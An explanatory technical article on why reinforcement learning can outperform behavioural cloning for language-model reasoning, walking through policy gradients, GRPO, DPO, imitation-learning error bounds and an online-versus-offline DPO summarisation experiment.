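# Why reinforcement learning can outperform behavioural cloning on reasoning tasks

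## Two ways to train a language model to reason

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives it fluent language and broad knowledge, but does not train it to work through problems consistently. To turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, they train it further, mainly with two methods. In behavioural cloning, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when applied to language models, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by people or stronger models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

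Reinforcement learning often produces a better reasoner than behavioural cloning does. This can happen even when the grades come from a second model whose training data contained nothing that the cloned model lacked. Researchers have offered several competing explanations for this surprising result, all of which use the same few mathematical ideas.

### The model as a policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe writing an answer as a series of decisions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the state at each step is the question plus every token written so far. The action is the choice of the next token, and its only effect is to add that token to the text. The process stops when the model produces an end token or reaches its token limit. The policy, written π, is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token in every state,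 so the language model itself is the policy.

A full attempt at a problem, reasoning and answer together, is a trace, and the number of tokens in it is the horizon, H. The probability that the policy produces a trace y for a problem x is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

If a model gives the three tokens in a trace probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the trace has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Both training methods change the network's parameters to make some traces more probable, which makes others less probable because the probabilities of all traces add up to one.

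### Cloning a worked solution

For behavioural cloning, the developer needs a set of problems, each with a demonstrated solution y*. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of each demonstrated token, summed over the solution. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives it in the standard form:

Loss = − Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

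For the three-token trace above, the terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which add up to 3.10. Most of the loss comes from the third token, where the model assigned the demonstrator's choice a low probability. Minimising this sum over the whole dataset is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable.

In this formula, the model always predicts the next token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, never from its own. The loss also does not depend on whether the answer is correct. It gives credit only for matching the demonstrator's tokens, so a different but equally correct solution gets none.

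### Rewarding the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning starts from a score. Let R(x, y) be the reward for trace y on problem x. The usual objective, which training tries to make large, is

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E denotes an average over problems and over traces that the policy itself samples. The second term is a penalty. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: it is the average, over the policy's own traces, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It equals zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy favours traces that the frozen copy would rarely write. The constant β sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues trace the penalty to settings with a learned reward, which is accurate only for text resembling the text it was fitted to. When a fixed rule supplies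 the reward, that worry falls away, and they set β to zero.

A grade of "right" or "wrong" has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Policy-gradient methods get round this by sampling traces and adjusting the probability of each in proportion to its reward. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a limit on the size of each update, and usually a second network that estimates the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and instead compares several attempts at the same problem. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats all three as ways of maximising the same expected reward.

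Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A simple policy gradient subtracts a baseline, here the group's average reward of 0.25, from each reward. Each correct attempt therefore gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update raises the log-probability of the correct attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones in proportion to these weights. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing it on average. The weights sum to zero (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25), so the model learns from the contrast between the attempts.

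*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the general rule for weighting attempts. When k of R attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1 − k/R and each failure gets −k/R. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves in some attempts but not others.

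The original form of GRPO also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the weights become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues object that this gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and they recommend using the reward minus the average, as the example does. The division doubles the weights when four of eight attempts succeed and triples them when only one does.

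On the same problem, cloning raises the probability of the one solution in the dataset and does not use the eight attempts. *DeepSeekMath* writes both methods as one formula, in which the update is a weighted sum of directions that each make one trace more likely. The methods differ in where the traces come from and how they are weighted. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise describes cloning as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset with every weight set to 1. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning lies between cloning and reinforcement learning. It samples attempts from the model, discards the wrong ones and clones the rest.

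| Method | Supplied solution | Each of 2 correct attempts | Each of 6 wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | – | – |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | – | 1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient with group average | – | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, original form | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The table does not show how much more feedback a demonstration gives than a graded attempt. A demonstration of a thousand tokens gives the optimiser a target at each of a thousand positions. A graded attempt of the same length gives it a single right-or-wrong grade, which carries at most one bit of information (about 0.81 bits when the chance of success is one in four). That grade applies equally to every token, so, as Mishra and colleagues point out, when an attempt succeeds because of a single good step, training reinforces the filler as much as that step. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model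 on grade-school mathematics and found that, with groups of either four or eight attempts, the attempts' contributions to the update lay along only about two independent directions. This result comes from one small model on one easy dataset, but it is consistent with graded attempts providing little information.

### Where the reward comes from

The formulas above leave R open, and developers fill it in three ways.

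The first is a reward model fitted to preferences. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a network to give the preferred answer a higher score. The network is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this kind of reward model, which suits qualities such as tone or helpfulness that nobody can check by rule.

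A learned verifier of correctness is also a network that outputs a score, but its training labels record whether an answer was right, not whether somebody liked it. *DeepSeekMath* trained its reward model this way, using labels from a rule that compared answers with known solutions. A learned verifier can give partial scores where the rule gives only 0 or 1, and some score each step of the reasoning. Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, without training them specially for the task.

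The third option is to compute the reward with a fixed program, in which case the reward is called verifiable. Commonly, a symbolic mathematics checker compares the final answer with the known one, or a compiler and a set of tests run the model's code (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). The program checks the answer, and perhaps its format, but not the reasoning behind it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer programs where they exist. Every prompt in that project could be checked automatically, so the developers did not have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

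One project may use all of these. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, the main reinforcement learning stage sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. A later stage, which trains a specialist in reasoning, uses another language model to judge answers in mathematics and science, and runs tests on code. The distinction still matters because an explanation of why reinforcement learning works may hold for one source of reward and fail for another. For example, reinforcement learning may work because the reward adds information that the demonstrations lack. That explanation can hold when a program checks answers against the correct one, but not when the reward model was trained on the same data as the policy.

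### Preferences, and a way to skip the reward model

Much of the theory concerns preference data, for which the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

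Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting a reward model means choosing the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and we cannot tell from the data how good an answer is in absolute terms. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this strong assumption for most of their analysis but concede that it is not reasonable when the data combine choices from many raters.

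Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same data and the same assumption, but fits the policy in one step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the derivation. For a given reward r, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Turning this around expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

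r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves a formula for the raters' choices that contains the policy and the reference model but no separate reward. DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under that formula. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so the formula gives each recorded choice a probability of 0.5. If β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5, the probability rises to σ(0.1 × 10), or about 0.73.

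DPO is an offline method that trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without sampling from the policy. The two-stage alternative fits a reward model to the same pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it, usually online, sampling new traces from the policy as it changes. DPO appears so often in experiments on this question because researchers can compare the two methods on the same preference data.

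### Both methods in one pipeline

Developers of current reasoning models use cloning first and then reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this recipe dominant and traces it to DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that made it widely known. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls it the "standard paradigm" and adds a third step, on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own traces and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained a separate expert in each field, such as mathematics or coding, using cloning and then GRPO, and merged the experts into one model by distillation. Some developers repeat the two steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the repeated version as "the same pipeline, rolled twice", with cloning to establish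 form and reinforcement learning to improve judgment.

The second stage takes a lot of compute. For each update of NVIDIA's reasoning specialist, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, 4,096 traces in all, with a limit of 131,072 tokens each. The stage can help even without new problems. *DeepSeekMath* ran reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions taken from the set already used for cloning, with 64 attempts per question, and the resulting model beat the cloned one on every benchmark reported. That was not a controlled comparison, since the second model had more training. But Swamy and colleagues find that online methods also beat offline ones in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons on preference data, even though going through a reward model can only lose information about the raters' choices. How can a longer procedure, with less information per attempt,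 produce a better model?

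## How copying errors grow with the length of a solution

The oldest explanation is that mistakes compound. A cloned model trains only on the demonstrator's text, but when it answers a question it has to continue its own. One wrong step takes it to a state that the demonstrator never visited and its training did not cover, so it is more likely to err again. This problem should grow with the length of the solution.

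Even without this feedback, longer solutions are more likely to contain an error. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right drops below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. That calculation ignores the possibility that a model recovers from an error, or that one error causes another. The classical theory of imitation learning, much of which comes from robotics, deals with both.

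### The classical bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy's regret, which is the demonstrator's average reward minus the policy's, can grow with the square of the horizon.

Suppose that, in states the demonstrator visits, the learner picks a different action with probability ε. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the learner would make εH mistakes on average in a trace of H steps. In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later step wrong too. The first mistake happens at step t with probability about ε, so adding up the expected number of wrong steps over all t gives about εH²/2. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is about 5 mistakes instead of 0.1.

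*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from sequence prediction in which a model predicts each output from the previous one. In training the model always sees the correct previous output, but in use it sees its own, so one error can make every later output wrong until a second error cancels the first. By the paper's formula, a model with a training error of 1% makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

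To see what this means for the amount of data, let R be the largest total reward that a trace can earn, n the number of demonstrations, and Π the set of policies that training can choose from. Assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that Π contains the demonstrator's policy, a condition called realizability. Standard learning theory then puts the error rate ε at no more than about log|Π|/n, leaving out constants. The chance of at least one mistake in a trace cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is Hε, and a mistake costs at most R. So

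regret ≤ R · H · ε ≈ R · H · log|Π| / n

If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the bound is quadratic in H. On a mathematics problem that a checker marks right or wrong, R is 1 and the bound is linear in H.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains by ordinary cloning, then acts by itself, and the expert records the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. These records are added to the dataset, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats, so the training data come to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

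How much this helps depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Suppose the learner takes a single wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the trace. The task is recoverable, with constant u, if this never costs more than u compared with letting the expert act throughout. In symbols, for every action a in every state s that the learner reaches,

Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a) ≤ u

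where π* is the expert's policy and Q* is the expected reward from that point on if the expert takes every later step.

The bound follows from transferring control of the trace from the expert to the learner one step at a time, starting with the first. Each handover changes one action, which differs from the expert's with probability ε and, when it does, reduces the total reward by at most u. After H handovers, regret is at most uHε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. With one point per step, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the classical bound for cloning is H²ε = 1,000, the entire reward. If an expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most 5 points, so u = 5, the new bound is 5.

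A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can usually steer back, so u is small. If the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as H and the improvement disappears. DAgger's guarantee also requires that some policy in Π can copy the expert in all the states that come up during training. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods in experiments that included a 3D racing game and Super Mario Bros.

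Reinforcement learning also trains on states that the learner reaches, but it uses a grade instead of the expert's labels. On the classical account, training on these states is why it outperforms cloning, and its advantage should grow as solutions get longer.

### A bound without the horizon

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that much of this disadvantage came from the analysis and not from cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the central result. Suppose that training minimises the usual cloning loss, known as the log loss, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator is also deterministic, regret is of order

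R · log|Π| / n

with no dependence on H.

The older argument multiplies the error at one step by the number of steps. But cloning with the log loss is maximum likelihood on complete traces, so we can count traces instead of steps. Suppose a deterministic candidate policy departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction p of traces. The chance that it still matches all n demonstrations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any such policy matches them all is at most |Π| · e^(−pn), which becomes small once p is somewhat larger than log|Π|/n. The fitted policy therefore departs from the demonstrator in no more than about that fraction of traces. A departure reduces the reward for a trace by at most R, however many further mistakes follow it.

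Language models share parameters across steps by using the same network at every position. This matters because a separate network for each step would make log|Π| itself proportional to H.

For a task with R = 1, solutions of H = 1,000 tokens, log|Π| = 1,000 and n = 100,000 demonstrations, the old bound is 1 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 10, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. The new bound is 0.01, so the clone's success rate is at most one percentage point below the demonstrator's, up to constants. Doubling the length of the solutions doubles the old bound but does not change the new one.

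Foster, Block and Misra also proved that methods like DAgger cannot improve on this worst-case guarantee without further assumptions. In their experiments on standard control tasks, regret did not grow with the horizon in the way the classical bound allows. Their results for language generation were less clear.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*. They trained a base model with GRPO and used the result as the expert. They then trained the original base model to imitate that expert, either by cloning or by on-policy distillation, in which the expert scores traces that the student writes. The student could represent the expert because the two had the same architecture. On Countdown, a number puzzle, and on two sets of mathematics problems, the cloned students matched the expert, and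 on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. If errors had compounded in the classical way, the cloned students should have done worse.

They did fall behind when the demonstrations came from elsewhere. For Countdown, the researchers used ready-made solutions, and for grade-school mathematics they used traces from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to demonstrations that the student cannot represent. This is plausible, but the outside demonstrations were also much less like what the base model would have written, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

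### Demonstrators that vary or make mistakes

The bound of R · log|Π|/n needs a deterministic demonstrator, and few demonstrators of reasoning are. A person or a language model will solve the same problem in different words on different days. For a stochastic demonstrator the general bound is R · √(log|Π|/n). It still does not contain H, but it shrinks more slowly with data. In the example above it is 0.1 instead of 0.01, and bringing it down to 0.01 would take 10 million demonstrations instead of 100,000. (Variety among correct solutions can also bring back a cost that grows with √H, under assumptions that a later section examines.)

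The number of traces needed does grow exponentially with length if the demonstrator makes random errors and the learner aims to match an error-free version of it. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model such a demonstrator as a clean expert whose action at each step has probability η of being replaced by noise. They prove that a learner with only a fixed set of these traces needs a number of them that grows as (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps, because a trace is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^H. With η = 0.01 and H = 1,000, that is about one trace in 23,000. If the learner can instead query the same noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of queries it needs grows only as a power of H, because a noisy label at one step does not affect the labels at the others.

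Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% of the expert's actions corrupted, and on grade-school mathematics, with the expert sampling at a temperature of 4, which makes its choice of tokens very erratic. Online distillation did much better than cloning on both tasks, but the two methods performed about equally well when the expert was clean. These noise levels are far higher than a developer would accept in a real teacher. Noise may still explain why some reports conflict. Sriraman and colleagues cite work in which on-policy distillation beats cloning even when teacher and student share an architecture, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no difference in that situation.

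### Demonstrators that the model cannot copy

Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. Theorists call this failure misspecification. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers but cannot recognise the hand gestures they respond to at an intersection. Such a learner will make some mistakes no matter how much data it has. It needs to know which mistakes have serious consequences, and the researchers argue that it can learn this only by acting and observing the results.

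Rohatgi and colleagues measure a cloned policy's error by the squared Hellinger distance between its distribution over traces and the demonstrator's. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. Even with unlimited data, cloning with the log loss can produce a policy whose distance from the demonstrator is of order H times the smallest distance that any policy in Π achieves.

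*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a model with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, using solutions of H = 1,000 tokens. In 999 problems out of 1,000, the demonstrator's tokens are fair coin flips between 0 and 1. In the remaining problem, the demonstrator writes a thousand 1s. With θ = 0, the model flips a fair coin everywhere, which is exactly right on all but the rare problem. Raising θ to 1 raises the probability of writing a 1 to 50.8% in the common problems and 73% in the rare one. The log loss is lower at θ = 1 because it adds up the loss on all thousand tokens of the rare problem. Averaged over all problems, the loss falls by about 0.38 from the rare problem and rises by about 0.12 from the common ones. But the model with θ = 1 still fails the rare problem, because it has practically no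 chance of writing a thousand 1s in a row, and it now gets the common problems slightly wrong.

No token in this example depends on an earlier one, so one mistake never leads to another. The dependence on length comes from the log loss, which weights a rare but badly fitted trace in proportion to its number of tokens. Another estimator avoids the problem, but Rohatgi and colleagues consider it impractical because it has to compare whole-trace probabilities across the policies in Π. They also show that any method that fits the policy one position at a time, including some that query the expert interactively, can suffer a factor of order H. Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to √H for a simple class of models with two possible tokens. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they proved that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from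 that class can do better in general.

These results concern how closely a learner matches the demonstrator's distribution, which is a stricter test than how many problems it solves. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Based on answer length alone, the two models were at least 30 percentage points apart in total variation distance, another measure of the gap between distributions. Their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points, so a small model can have accuracy similar to its teacher's without closely matching its distribution.

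Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse reward directly, and find a limit on cloning that applies even when H = 1. Suppose the expert nearly always solves a problem by a short route that the student cannot follow, and only one in C demonstrations shows a longer route that the student can follow. In the worst case, the student's regret is then of order C · log|Π|/n, up to a maximum of 1. If C is 100, the bound of 0.01 in the earlier example becomes a regret of order 1, even though the expert and some policy available to the student are both always right. A student that learns from its own attempts depends on how often its base model takes the longer route, rather than on how often the expert does.

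An expert's policy may include many arbitrary choices between equally good actions, and a clone has to reproduce them all. The expert's value function, which gives the expected reward after each action, can be simpler. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner which queries the expert in the states it reaches itself can succeed even if it can represent only the value function, and that no method using a fixed dataset can do so in general. On standard control tasks, their algorithm outperformed both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

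### Recovering from a mistake in text

When a language model writes a wrong line, that line stays in its context, because each state contains every earlier token. A car that has left its lane, by contrast, can return to it, and its position then carries no record of the error. The model can recover only by writing a correction, and polished solutions contain few corrections for it to copy.

Several studies suggest that errors already in the text make further errors more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses reasoning traces in which the error rate was 8.9% for steps that followed an error and 3.1% for steps that followed a correct one. But errors could also cluster this way because some problems are harder, even if one error doesn't cause another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides stronger evidence, because the researchers changed what the model could see.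 When they removed older turns from the context, so that fewer past errors were visible, the model stayed accurate for longer. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the same line of experiments, in which models had to look up numbers and keep a running sum. Larger models were just as prone to the effect, but it disappeared when the models reasoned at length before each answer.

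That last finding does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which developers use to train such reasoning, because reasoning at length also lets a model work out each step afresh. Errors also do not grow with length in all kinds of text. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that older language models lost some quality when they continued their own text, but that the loss did not grow as the text got longer. A mistake probably does less harm to the text that follows it in ordinary prose than in a running sum.

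### The demonstrator as a ceiling

Every guarantee for cloning in this section limits how far the learner falls short of a demonstrator. With unlimited data and a model able to represent the demonstrator, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator solves 60% of problems, so does a perfect clone. Better imitation methods reach this level with less data but do not raise it. The clean expert of Sriraman and colleagues is a partial exception, because the learner can outperform the noisy teacher it queries, but only up to the level of the clean policy from which the teacher's noisy answers are derived.

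Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so any change that raises the reward counts as an improvement, whether or not a demonstrator would have made it. Imitation learning methods that incorporated rewards also allowed this. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) points to AggreVaTe, a 2014 successor to DAgger. AggreVaTe scores each choice by the total cost that follows, not by whether it matches the expert's, so a learner can do better than an imperfect expert. In practice, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, because a policy that never solves a problem gets no successful attempts to reinforce.

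In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, cloning was enough to copy the expert and needed far fewer samples than reinforcement learning did. But the expert existed only because reinforcement learning, using a program that checked answers, had first improved on the base model.

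## Why a reward model should not help in theory, and does in practice

A reward model fitted to preference data adds no information beyond that data, unlike a program that checks answers. Yet a policy trained against the reward model still tends to be better than one trained directly on the same data. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two policies should be identical under idealised assumptions, but in an experiment that came close to meeting those assumptions, the policy trained against the reward model was clearly better.

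### No new information

The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, applies to a chain of quantities in which each depends only on the one before. Let W stand for what the raters want, D for their recorded choices, r̂ for the reward model fitted to D, and π̂ for the policy trained against r̂. Then

I(W; π̂) ≤ I(W; r̂) ≤ I(W; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each step can lose information about the raters' wishes but cannot add any. The base model also contains some information about what people like, but both methods start from it.

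Sampling from the policy adds no new information about the raters' preferences. Suppose the raters compared summaries A and B, and the policy now writes a new summary, C. No rater has seen C, so its score comes only from r̂. In a game or on a robot, the environment returns a real outcome for each attempt. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They would expect online training to outperform offline training if it had access to the true reward, but see no obvious reason for it to do so with a reward model fitted to the same data.

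The inequality limits how much information is available, not how well a training algorithm uses it. A sorted list contains no more information than an unsorted one but is much easier to search. So a reward model could still help by making the same information easier to use.

### Two routes to the same policy

The equivalence theorems rule out even that kind of help in an idealised case. They use KL divergence in both directions. The forward divergence, KL(data ‖ model), averages over the data, and minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood. The reverse divergence, KL(policy ‖ target), averages over the policy's own traces. Projecting a distribution onto a class of models means finding the member of the class with the smallest divergence.

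Swamy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward model. A global one reads a whole trace and outputs a single number. A local one is a policy used to score a trace by its log-probability under that policy, log π(y | x).

Let R be the set of global reward models that training can choose from, and R(Π) the set of local ones that the policies in Π provide. The main assumption is that the two sets contain the same functions.

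The first stage of the two-stage method chooses the r in R that maximises

Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the recorded pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one. This is a forward KL projection of the data onto R. The offline method maximises the same expression over R(Π), and so gets a policy directly.

The second stage trains a policy against the fitted reward r̂. To keep the algebra short, the first theorem leaves out the reference model and sets β to 1. The policy maximises E[r̂] + H(π), where the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's own traces, and is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. This version of the problem is known as soft reinforcement learning. Now define a target distribution p*(y | x) = exp(r̂(x, y)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Substituting this into the definition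 of the reverse divergence gives

KL(π ‖ p*) = E[log π − r̂ + log Z] = E[log Z] − (E[r̂] + H(π))

Since Z does not depend on the policy, maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence. Soft reinforcement learning is therefore a reverse KL projection of p* onto Π.

If R and R(Π) are the same set, the two first stages maximise the same expression over the same functions, so they find the same solution. The fitted reward r̂ is then the log-probability under the offline policy, and exp(r̂) is that policy. That policy is already in Π, so the second projection does not change it.

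For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference implies a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.10, so the fitted rewards are 2.20, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are 9, 3 and 1, so soft reinforcement learning gives the answers probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. The offline method fits a policy in which A is three times as likely as B, and B is three times as likely as C. The only such policy has the same three probabilities.

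A second theorem restores the reference model and shows that the two-stage method gives the same policy as DPO. If the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, both methods multiply these by 9, 3 and 1, then rescale them to sum to 1, which gives 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. This theorem also requires Π to contain the policies that fit the data best of all possible policies.

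Both theorems assume perfect optimisation, but they hold for any amount of preference data. The first version of the paper also assumed a single best solution. The ICLR submission drops this assumption and proves that the two methods have the same set of best solutions. This matters because a limited dataset usually leaves many policies tied for best.

### When self-play amounts to copying

The first version also contains a related result about demonstrations, which the ICLR submission leaves out. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning, 2024) uses each demonstration as the preferred answer and a sample from the current model as the rejected one. The model appears to learn more from the demonstrations this way than through cloning, because it also learns what to avoid.

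Swamy and colleagues analysed a linear form of SPIN, in which every pair has the same weight in the update. The update is then the ordinary cloning update minus a term that averages the gradient of log π(y | x) over the model's own samples. That average is always zero:

Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The model's probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. It follows that the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the model's own samples, is also zero. For example, if two possible answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the derivatives of their log-probabilities with respect to p are 1/p and −1/(1 − p), and their weighted average is 1 − 1 = 0. Penalising all of the model's own samples equally is like giving every trace the same reward, which adds nothing to the expected gradient. Linear SPIN therefore has the same expected gradient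 as SFT.

This result needs no assumption about R or Π, but it does not cover SPIN in its usual form, where the logistic loss weights some pairs more than others. Samples from the policy can make a difference only if something distinguishes among them, as a reward does.

Swamy and colleagues remark that the equivalence argument also works for reward models learned from right-or-wrong labels. But the argument does not apply to all reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards maximises the average of p, the chance of solving a problem, whereas maximum likelihood maximises the average of log p. The slope of log p is 1/p, so under maximum likelihood a small gain on a problem with a 10% success rate counts nine times as much as the same gain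 on one with a 90% success rate. Under standard reinforcement learning, the two gains count equally.

### The experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on summarisation, not reasoning. Their models summarised forum posts in at most 53 tokens, and no program can mark such a summary right or wrong. The experiment can show whether a reward model helps when it has no extra information, but not how much it would help on a long mathematical solution.

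The researchers used small open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate human-written summaries, then used about 93,000 human preference pairs in two ways. In the offline arm, they ran DPO on the pairs. In the online arm, they fitted a global reward model to the same pairs, starting from the cloned checkpoint and adding one linear layer to produce the score. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO with the top summary as preferred and the bottom one as rejected.

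Both arms used the same loss and hyperparameters, so only the training pairs differed. The researchers also tuned offline DPO until it scored well above the results in earlier work. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries of 600 posts against human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
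|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the cloned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

When both methods started from the cloned model and took the same number of training steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. Each win rate was measured on 600 posts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so a difference of 1 or 2 points could easily be noise, but a gap of about 6 points at both sizes is less likely to be. Adding an online round to the offline model also raised the smaller model's win rate from 49.7% to 59.3%. A second pass over the human pairs raised it only to 52.2%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

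The first version of the paper has two checks that the ICLR submission omits. In one, the researchers measured the training objective itself, which combines the fit to the preference data with the KL penalty, instead of using GPT-4o as a judge. The online round improved the offline policy on this measure too, so the gain was not due only to how GPT-4o judges. In the other, they trained on smaller fractions of the preference data, and the gap stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 points. That is wider than the gap in the table, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

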